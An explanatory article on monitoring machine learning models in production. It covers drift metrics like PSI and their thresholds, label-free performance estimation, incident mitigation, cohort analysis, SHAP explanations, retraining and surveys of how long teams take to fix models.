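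Earth mover's distance accounts for how far values move between bins, which the other measures leave out. Suppose delivery times fall into five ten-minute bins with 20% of orders in each, and half the orders in the fastest bin become slower. PSI is 0.11 whether they move to the next bin or to the slowest one. Earth mover's distance is 0.1 bins in the first case and 0.4 in the second, which better reflects what customers experience.

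### Thresholds and sample size

In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) attribute the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use these thresholds without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

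Small samples raise PSI even when nothing has changed. If a feature has ten equal bins, each should get five records from a sample of 50, but by chance some will get three and others seven. Each of these differences adds to PSI, so they can't cancel out. For B bins and samples of n and m records, PSI without drift averages roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). This is because PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, a result Ba credits to Yurdakul and a co-author. With ten bins and a very large reference sample, the average is about 0.18 for 50 current records and 0.009 for 1,000.

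Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several sample sizes. With 50 records, ten bins and no drift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples, so a bank following the rule would often rebuild a sound model. With five bins, PSI reached 0.25 in 2% of samples. With 200 records, the share was 0% for both five and ten bins.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With a PSI threshold of 0.2, there were false alarms on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 29 days at 100, and on between one and two days at 200. Chance variation across evenly filled bins wouldn't cause so many alarms at 100 records a day, so nearly empty bins probably contributed.

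With large samples, by contrast, the rule of thumb for PSI can dismiss a real change. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) considers ten equal bins in which one falls to 5% and another rises to 15%. PSI is 0.055, which counts as no substantial change under the rule of thumb. But with 100,000 borrowers, chance alone would push PSI above 0.00017 only 5% of the time, so this change is almost certainly real. The paper also shows that PSI depends heavily on the choice of bins. If the ten bins alternate between 5% and 15%, PSI is 0.275, but merging each adjacent pair gives five bins of 20% and a PSI of zero.

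A purely statistical threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because with enough data every trivial change is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male. With samples of 100,000, a standard test detects the change, but few bankers would care. Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any category, then test whether the actual shift is larger. Arize suggests setting each feature's threshold from its own past PSI values, which allows for the usual noise if the sample size stays about the same.

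### Whether drift predicts worse performance

A well-chosen threshold can show that a team's data has changed, but not whether the model has got worse. One section of Dhinakaran's playbook is headed "Drift is a Proxy for Performance", but its text claims only that a change in predictions can "potentially" signal a change in performance.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example of harmless drift. If one of a model's features is random noise, shifting it changes the data but shouldn't make the predictions worse. A test on that feature would still raise an alert and might lead the team to retrain the model unnecessarily.

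The lender example in the previous section is less clear-cut. The share of applicants with missed payments rose from 20% to 50%, which gives a PSI of 0.42 for that feature, far above the threshold, yet the model's risk estimates of 5% and 30% were still correct. Even so, if the lender classed everyone as likely to repay, its accuracy would fall from 90% on the old applicants to 82.5% on the new ones. Drift would have been a correct warning sign of that fall, but retraining wouldn't reverse it, because the new applicants are harder to predict.

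In the lender's other scenario, the mix of applicants stayed the same but the default rate rose in one group and fell in the other. The inputs, and therefore the predictions, didn't change, so PSI is zero for both. It is also zero for outcomes, because the overall default rate was still 10%. Arize recommends using PSI on predictions and outcomes to monitor concept drift, but that would not detect the drift here. Comparing predicted and actual default rates within each group would reveal the error, but only after borrowers had time to default. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a realistic version, in which inflation or higher interest rates make customers less able to pay while the measured population looks stable.

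Dhinakaran acknowledges part of this problem. In the October 2020 article, she notes that a drifting feature may have little influence on the model, and that predictions can change harmlessly when a company enters a new market. The white paper advises teams to read drift alongside performance metrics and investigate only the changes that matter. This is good advice when outcomes arrive quickly. But a lender waiting a year for defaults most needs a proxy during that wait, when it has no current performance figures.

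Huyen, in her 2022 notes, is more sceptical about monitoring features. She considers it useful for debugging but not for detecting drops in performance, because features shift all the time and most shifts are benign. A team that gets an alert for each shift will soon ignore the alerts.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Researchers have tried to estimate performance directly from unlabelled data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tested two methods on a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Importance weighting gives more weight to old, labelled records that resemble current users, on the assumption that similar users still behave the same way. Optimal transport matches current records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes, on the assumption that only the recorded values have changed.

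Leest and colleagues made users less active in one scenario. In another, they simulated a failed database join that recorded zero activity for half the users, although their behaviour hadn't changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The first column of results gives the error from assuming that performance hadn't changed.

| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
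|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true but did worse than assuming no change when it was false. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better than either method. Both changes lower recorded activity, so a team can't tell from a drift score which method to trust. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline, then reproducing both the faults and the population change on labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults, but it depends on the team having instrumented the part of the pipeline that broke.

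Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models. Their training method produces a model and many plausible variants of it. On held-out data, they record how often the model disagrees with the variant that differs from it most. If disagreement on new data is unusually high, the system raises an alert. In tests on images and medical records, the method raised few false alarms when a shift in the data was harmless and was competitive with other methods at detecting harmful shifts.

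None of these methods can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the lender's second scenario, the applicants look the same as before, so any calculation based only on their features and the model's predictions gives the same answer. Late payments could reveal the problem within months, because they depend on how borrowers now behave.

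## From an alert to a cause

After an alert, a team has to stop the damage and find the fault. In *Move Fast Without Breaking Things in ML* (August 2021), Nugman and Dhinakaran describe such an incident at an online shop. At three in the morning, the chief technology officer calls an engineer because purchases have collapsed in a newly launched market. Nobody knows yet whether a model caused the drop.

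### The failing shop search

The engineer finds that far fewer shoppers are clicking on the top search results, which suggests a problem with the model that ranks them. Before looking for the cause, the team restores the previous ranking model or switches to a simple rule, such as showing products in the order an ordinary text search returns them. The repair may mean fixing a data source, retraining the model or designing a new one.

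Nugman and Dhinakaran call the quick fix mitigation and the lasting one remediation. They put mitigation first because time is short. A service that aims to be available 99.95% of the time can be down for about five of the 10,080 minutes in a week. If there is one incident a week, the team has five minutes to notice and stop it. Nobody can diagnose and retrain a model that quickly, but a team can restore an old version if it has kept one and rehearsed the switch.

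Traffic determines whether five minutes is enough even to notice the problem. Suppose 40% of searches normally lead to a click on a top result, and a bad model lowers this to 30%. At 1,000 searches a minute, chance typically moves the figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so the drop is obvious within a minute. A new market with 20 searches a minute produces only 100 in five minutes, so chance moves the figure by about five points and a ten-point drop is much less conclusive. The target also comes from ordinary software, which is usually either up or down. A search page full of irrelevant products is still up, so the team has to decide how bad the results must be to count as an outage.

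Rolling back works best when a recent release caused the fault. Nugman and Dhinakaran say that in their experience, changes people make to code or configuration trigger well over 90% of outages. But if shoppers' behaviour or the incoming data has changed, the old model may do just as badly. A simple rule may work better in that case, because it relies less on past patterns. According to ACM Queue, it is also hard to decide what to revert, because the model, its data and the software that runs it depend on one another. For example, an old ranking model may need a feature that the pipeline no longer calculates.

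A rollback also tests the diagnosis. Clicks on the top results could fall because the model is bad, or because a new banner pushes the results down the page. If clicks recover after the rollback, the model was probably at fault. The evidence is stronger if the team rolls back the model for only half the shoppers and compares the two halves, though the other half then gets bad results for longer.

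### Cohort analysis

To find the cause, a team can measure performance separately for cohorts, groups of predictions that share some property. In its ebook, Arize AI gives the example of a credit model that is 90% accurate overall but does terribly on people who have recently defaulted. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers.

| Applicants | Predictions | Right last month | Right this month |
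|---|---|---|---|
| Recent defaulters | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 950 | 885 (93%) | 885 (93%) |
| All | 1,000 | 925 (92.5%) | 900 (90%) |

The recent defaulters make up 5% of this month's predictions but 35 of the 100 errors. The model's accuracy is 30% for them and 93% for everyone else. The 30% is based on only 50 predictions, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is far smaller than the gap between the two groups.

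However, this month's column alone doesn't explain the alert. If the model had also been right about only 15 recent defaulters last month, its weakness on that group would be long-standing, and the team would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the recent drop. Arize AI therefore recommends an alert for each important cohort, with a threshold based on the model's performance on that cohort in training or at launch.

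### Explanations and SHAP values

Once the team has found a bad cohort, it can ask which features drove the model's predictions. Arize AI distinguishes three levels of explanation. A global explanation averages each feature's influence over all predictions, a cohort explanation averages it over one group, and a local explanation covers a single prediction. A feature's importance can differ between levels, as in the ebook's credit example, where the most important feature for customers under 30 isn't the most important one overall. A lender needs local explanations to tell a rejected applicant which features counted most.

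SHAP values provide all three. Each feature's SHAP value is its share of the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default on average and 34% for an applicant with missed payments and a low income. From the missed payments alone, the model would predict 25%, and from the income alone, 14%.

Adding missed payments first raises the risk by 15 points, and income then adds 9. If income comes first, it adds 4 points and missed payments add 20. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 17.5 points for missed payments and 6.5 for income. These sum to 24, the full gap between 10% and 34%. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so software usually approximates the values or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

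SHAP values explain a prediction but don't show why it was wrong. Ranking features by their current influence can hide a fault. If a lender's income feed fails and the system gives every applicant the median income, income will probably have little influence on any prediction and drop down the ranking. An engineer would notice this only by comparing the ranking with an earlier one. Arize AI advises using explanations to decide where to look first and warns against treating them as a "silver bullet".

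### Performance tracing

The two articles from early 2022 aim to make this search systematic. In *ML Troubleshooting Is Too Hard Today*, Arize AI describes an engineer whose fraud model is missing fraudulent payments, costing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The engineer pulls a million predictions from the logs and sees little wrong overall. After days or weeks of writing scripts to split the data, the engineer finds that the model does worse in California, where it has missed some scam merchants.

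The article recommends automatic alerts based on the model's own record, such as its performance over the past 30 days. But it sets the threshold at a change of one standard deviation, which is too sensitive. If the daily figures follow a normal distribution, a healthy model would look at least that much worse than usual on about 16% of days, or about five days a month.

In *Introducing ML Performance Tracing*, Dhinakaran follows the same incident after the alert. Arize AI's *Key Components of Observability* describes the full method. The engineer compares the model's current performance with a baseline, or runs an older model on the same data. They then look for the groups that account for the drop, and finally for the reason the model performs badly on them.

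To rank the groups, Arize AI calculates a performance impact score, which is the gap between a group's performance and the average, multiplied by the group's share of the predictions. However, Arize AI's *The Next Evolutionary Step In Model Performance Management* (2022) multiplies by the share on one page and divides by it on the next. The table applies both formulas to an example from Arize AI's *What Is Performance Impact Score?*, in which the model makes 10,000 predictions and is right 90% of the time.

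| Group | Predictions | Accuracy | Gap in points | Gap × share | Gap ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 85% | 5 | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| B | 100 | 40% | 50 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 88% | 2 | 0.4 | 10 |

Multiplying is correct because group A's score of 2.0 means that overall accuracy would rise by two points if the model did as well on A as it does on average. Dividing would lead the engineer to group B, where a complete fix would raise overall accuracy by half a point. But a group that has always been difficult can also have a high score, so the engineer should check how the score has changed. In the credit example, the score for recent defaulters rose from 0.6 last month to 3.0.

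In Arize AI's example, the score leads to one merchant, scammeds.com, which accounts for about 15% of transactions and on which the model is only 5% accurate. Arize says the merchant lowers performance by 30%, but a group with 15% of transactions can't lower overall accuracy by more than 15 points, even if the model gets every one wrong, so the 30% must refer to something else. An engineer could also find a merchant that large near the top of a list of merchants by volume. The score is more useful for problems that appear only when the engineer combines several features.

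### Chance findings and false causes

Searching many groups also turns up some that look bad only by chance. As the first section showed, 20 features with five bands each give 4,750 groups from pairs of features. Suppose each group has 50 predictions and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. By chance alone, nearly 120 groups would have a measured accuracy of 80% or less, and one or two would have 72% or less. An engineer who saw only the worst group could easily invent an explanation for it.

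The recent defaulters' 30% is far too low to be this kind of luck, but a group's 75% might be. The engineer can check by looking for suspicious groups in one half of the data and measuring them again in the other half, or in next week's predictions. Arize AI's articles describe a computer searching all the combinations but don't mention this check.

Even a real difference only shows where the model fails. Arize AI lists three common reasons: bad data, drift and labelling errors. In one of its examples, a ride-hailing app gives wrong arrival times because the recorded pickup point is always half a mile off. In another, a house-price model predicts badly in one zip code because its training data gives the area two city names, one of them the more expensive "North Hollywood". In both cases, an engineer could find the group with poor predictions from the model's records, but would have to trace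 the pickup point back through the pipeline to find where the error arises. The best way to confirm a cause is to correct the suspected fault and see whether performance recovers.

### Retraining

Nugman and Dhinakaran say the most common advice after an incident is "Just retrain it!" Retraining makes sense when the world has changed and the new data is sound. If the change looks permanent, they suggest building the training set from recent data. If it is seasonal, the team can train a model for the season or add a feature that identifies the season. If a new kind of case is very different from the rest, it may need its own model, with another model to route each case to the right one.

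Adding the latest data may not be enough. If a team adds 10,000 new records to a million old ones, the new records make up only about 1% of the data and may hardly affect the model. Counting each new record ten times raises their weight to about 9%. But if the team gives them too much weight, the model may get worse at cases it used to handle well. Arize AI suggests testing the retrained model on two held-back samples, one from all the data and one from the recent data, and adjusting the weight until the model does well enough on both.

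Retraining fails when the fault is in the data. If a feature is in the wrong units, a model retrained on it may adapt to the error, then fail again when somebody corrects the feed. Retraining also has to wait for ground truth, which lenders get months late. In the fraud example, a model retrained to flag scammeds.com may miss the same fraudster under a new name. Blocking the merchant would stop the losses sooner, while the team looks for features that fraudulent merchants share.

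Arize AI accepts that some changes are too fundamental for retraining to handle. If the retrained model still can't reach an acceptable validation score, the team may need new features or a different type of model.

### Observing the whole pipeline

The methods described so far use a model's features, predictions and outcomes. Shankar and Parameswaran argue that tools limited to features and predictions can't locate faults earlier in the pipeline. They propose recording the inputs and outputs of every step, from cleaning the raw data to making the prediction. They would also record which step produced each piece of data. Engineers would add short annotations to their existing code instead of rewriting it for a new system.

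Their proposal has three stages. Detection estimates the model's accuracy, even when some outcomes are missing. Diagnosis looks for steps with faulty data. Reaction ranks possible repairs by how much they are likely to improve the model. To rank them, the system calculates how many standard deviations each column of data has moved from its recent behaviour, then traces these scores back from the predictions through the earlier steps.

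Shankar and Parameswaran illustrate the diagnosis stage with a model that predicts whether New York taxi passengers will tip more than 20%. They trained it on trips from January 2020 and compared later weeks with that month. A standard statistical test found significant drift throughout, so it gave no useful warning. They also trained a second model to tell January's trips from later ones. It began to distinguish them in late March, just as the tipping model's accuracy began to fall. The second method looks promising, but the pandemic was an unusually large change.

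They also describe two real faults at a company whose app recommends content, with some details changed for confidentiality. In one, the job that updated information about users had not run for weeks, so the models did badly on people who had just signed up. Cohort analysis could have traced the errors to new users, but not to the stopped job. The repair tool found a growing number of missing values in the columns the job produced.

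In the other case, a new version of the app had no sound. Most drift checks raised an alert for every column, which didn't help locate the cause. The repair tool narrowed the search by giving its highest scores to columns about sound. An engineer still had to guess that the audio was broken and confirm it by finding the faulty change in the release history.

This approach covers more than Dhinakaran's, but it requires more work and storage. Shankar once worked at a start-up that had to purge its logs every few months, and the proposal would keep only samples of some data. Much of the system was still a plan in 2021, and the two cases don't show how often it would point to the wrong step.

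### How long teams take to fix a model

According to the interview study *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), knowledge of how companies run their models came largely from white papers, anecdotes and opinion pieces. Arize AI tried to supply figures by surveying 945 people in November and December 2021, and reported the answers in *The Industry Is Ready for Machine Learning Observability At Scale*. The company recruited respondents through industry publications, newsletters and online communities, and offered prize draws for gift cards and a guided meditation session.

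Data scientists and ML engineers made up 38.8% of the sample, or about 367 people. Of these, 84.3% said the time it takes to detect and diagnose problems was an issue at least some of the time, and 26.2% said their team took a week or more to detect and fix a problem. The second figure is more informative, since almost any team will sometimes find diagnosis slow. But it includes time spent waiting for outcomes and retraining, which finding the cause faster wouldn't shorten.

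The report notes that selection bias may have affected its results. People who read newsletters about running models and choose to answer a survey about observability may have more trouble with their models than most. In *Three Takeaways From Our Survey Of Top ML Teams*, Dhinakaran goes straight from the delays to recommending an observability platform, which her company sells. But the survey didn't test whether teams with such a platform fix their models faster.

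Naveed, Grundy and colleagues found shorter delays in an independent survey of 91 people in 11 countries, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). They recruited 63 unpaid respondents through social media and direct messages, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer.

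Of these respondents, 16% took a week or more to identify and resolve a problem, and about 40% took at least three days. The 16% is only about 15 people, and the figure also covers slow responses and overloaded servers, which can be easier to spot than a gradual loss of accuracy. So the gap between 26.2% and 16% doesn't show that teams got faster between 2021 and 2025. Both surveys suggest that long delays are common, though most teams finish within a week.

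The independent survey gives less support to Dhinakaran's emphasis on causes. When respondents chose how they wanted monitoring tools to improve, only 7% of their choices were for explanations of problems and their root causes, the lowest share of the eight listed options. Automatic setup received 19%, better performance monitoring 18% and recommended fixes 12%. Some people who want a recommended fix may assume that the tool will find the cause first. But many teams seem to be struggling with an earlier stage, since 23% of respondents didn't monitor their models and those who described their difficulties often mentioned extra work and false alarms.

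*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, also documents the difficulties, drawing on seven surveys of 720 practitioners and eight interview studies of 126. But asking people about their problems can't show how much a tool would help. A direct test would be to plant the same faults in several copies of a pipeline and time engineers as they look for the causes, some with the tool and some without.

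Maria Vechtomova, a specialist in running machine learning systems, says that language models have not changed the fundamentals. Naveed and colleagues' results partly support this. Their respondents named generative AI more often than any other technique, and reported both drift and invented answers in these systems. Comparing versions and rolling back a bad release still make sense. But some respondents checked generative systems by hand because they couldn't find suitable tools, and one said that generic monitors weren't feasible because answers vary so much between domains. Another blamed poor responses on unreliable models from outside suppliers, which a customer may be unable to retrain or roll back.
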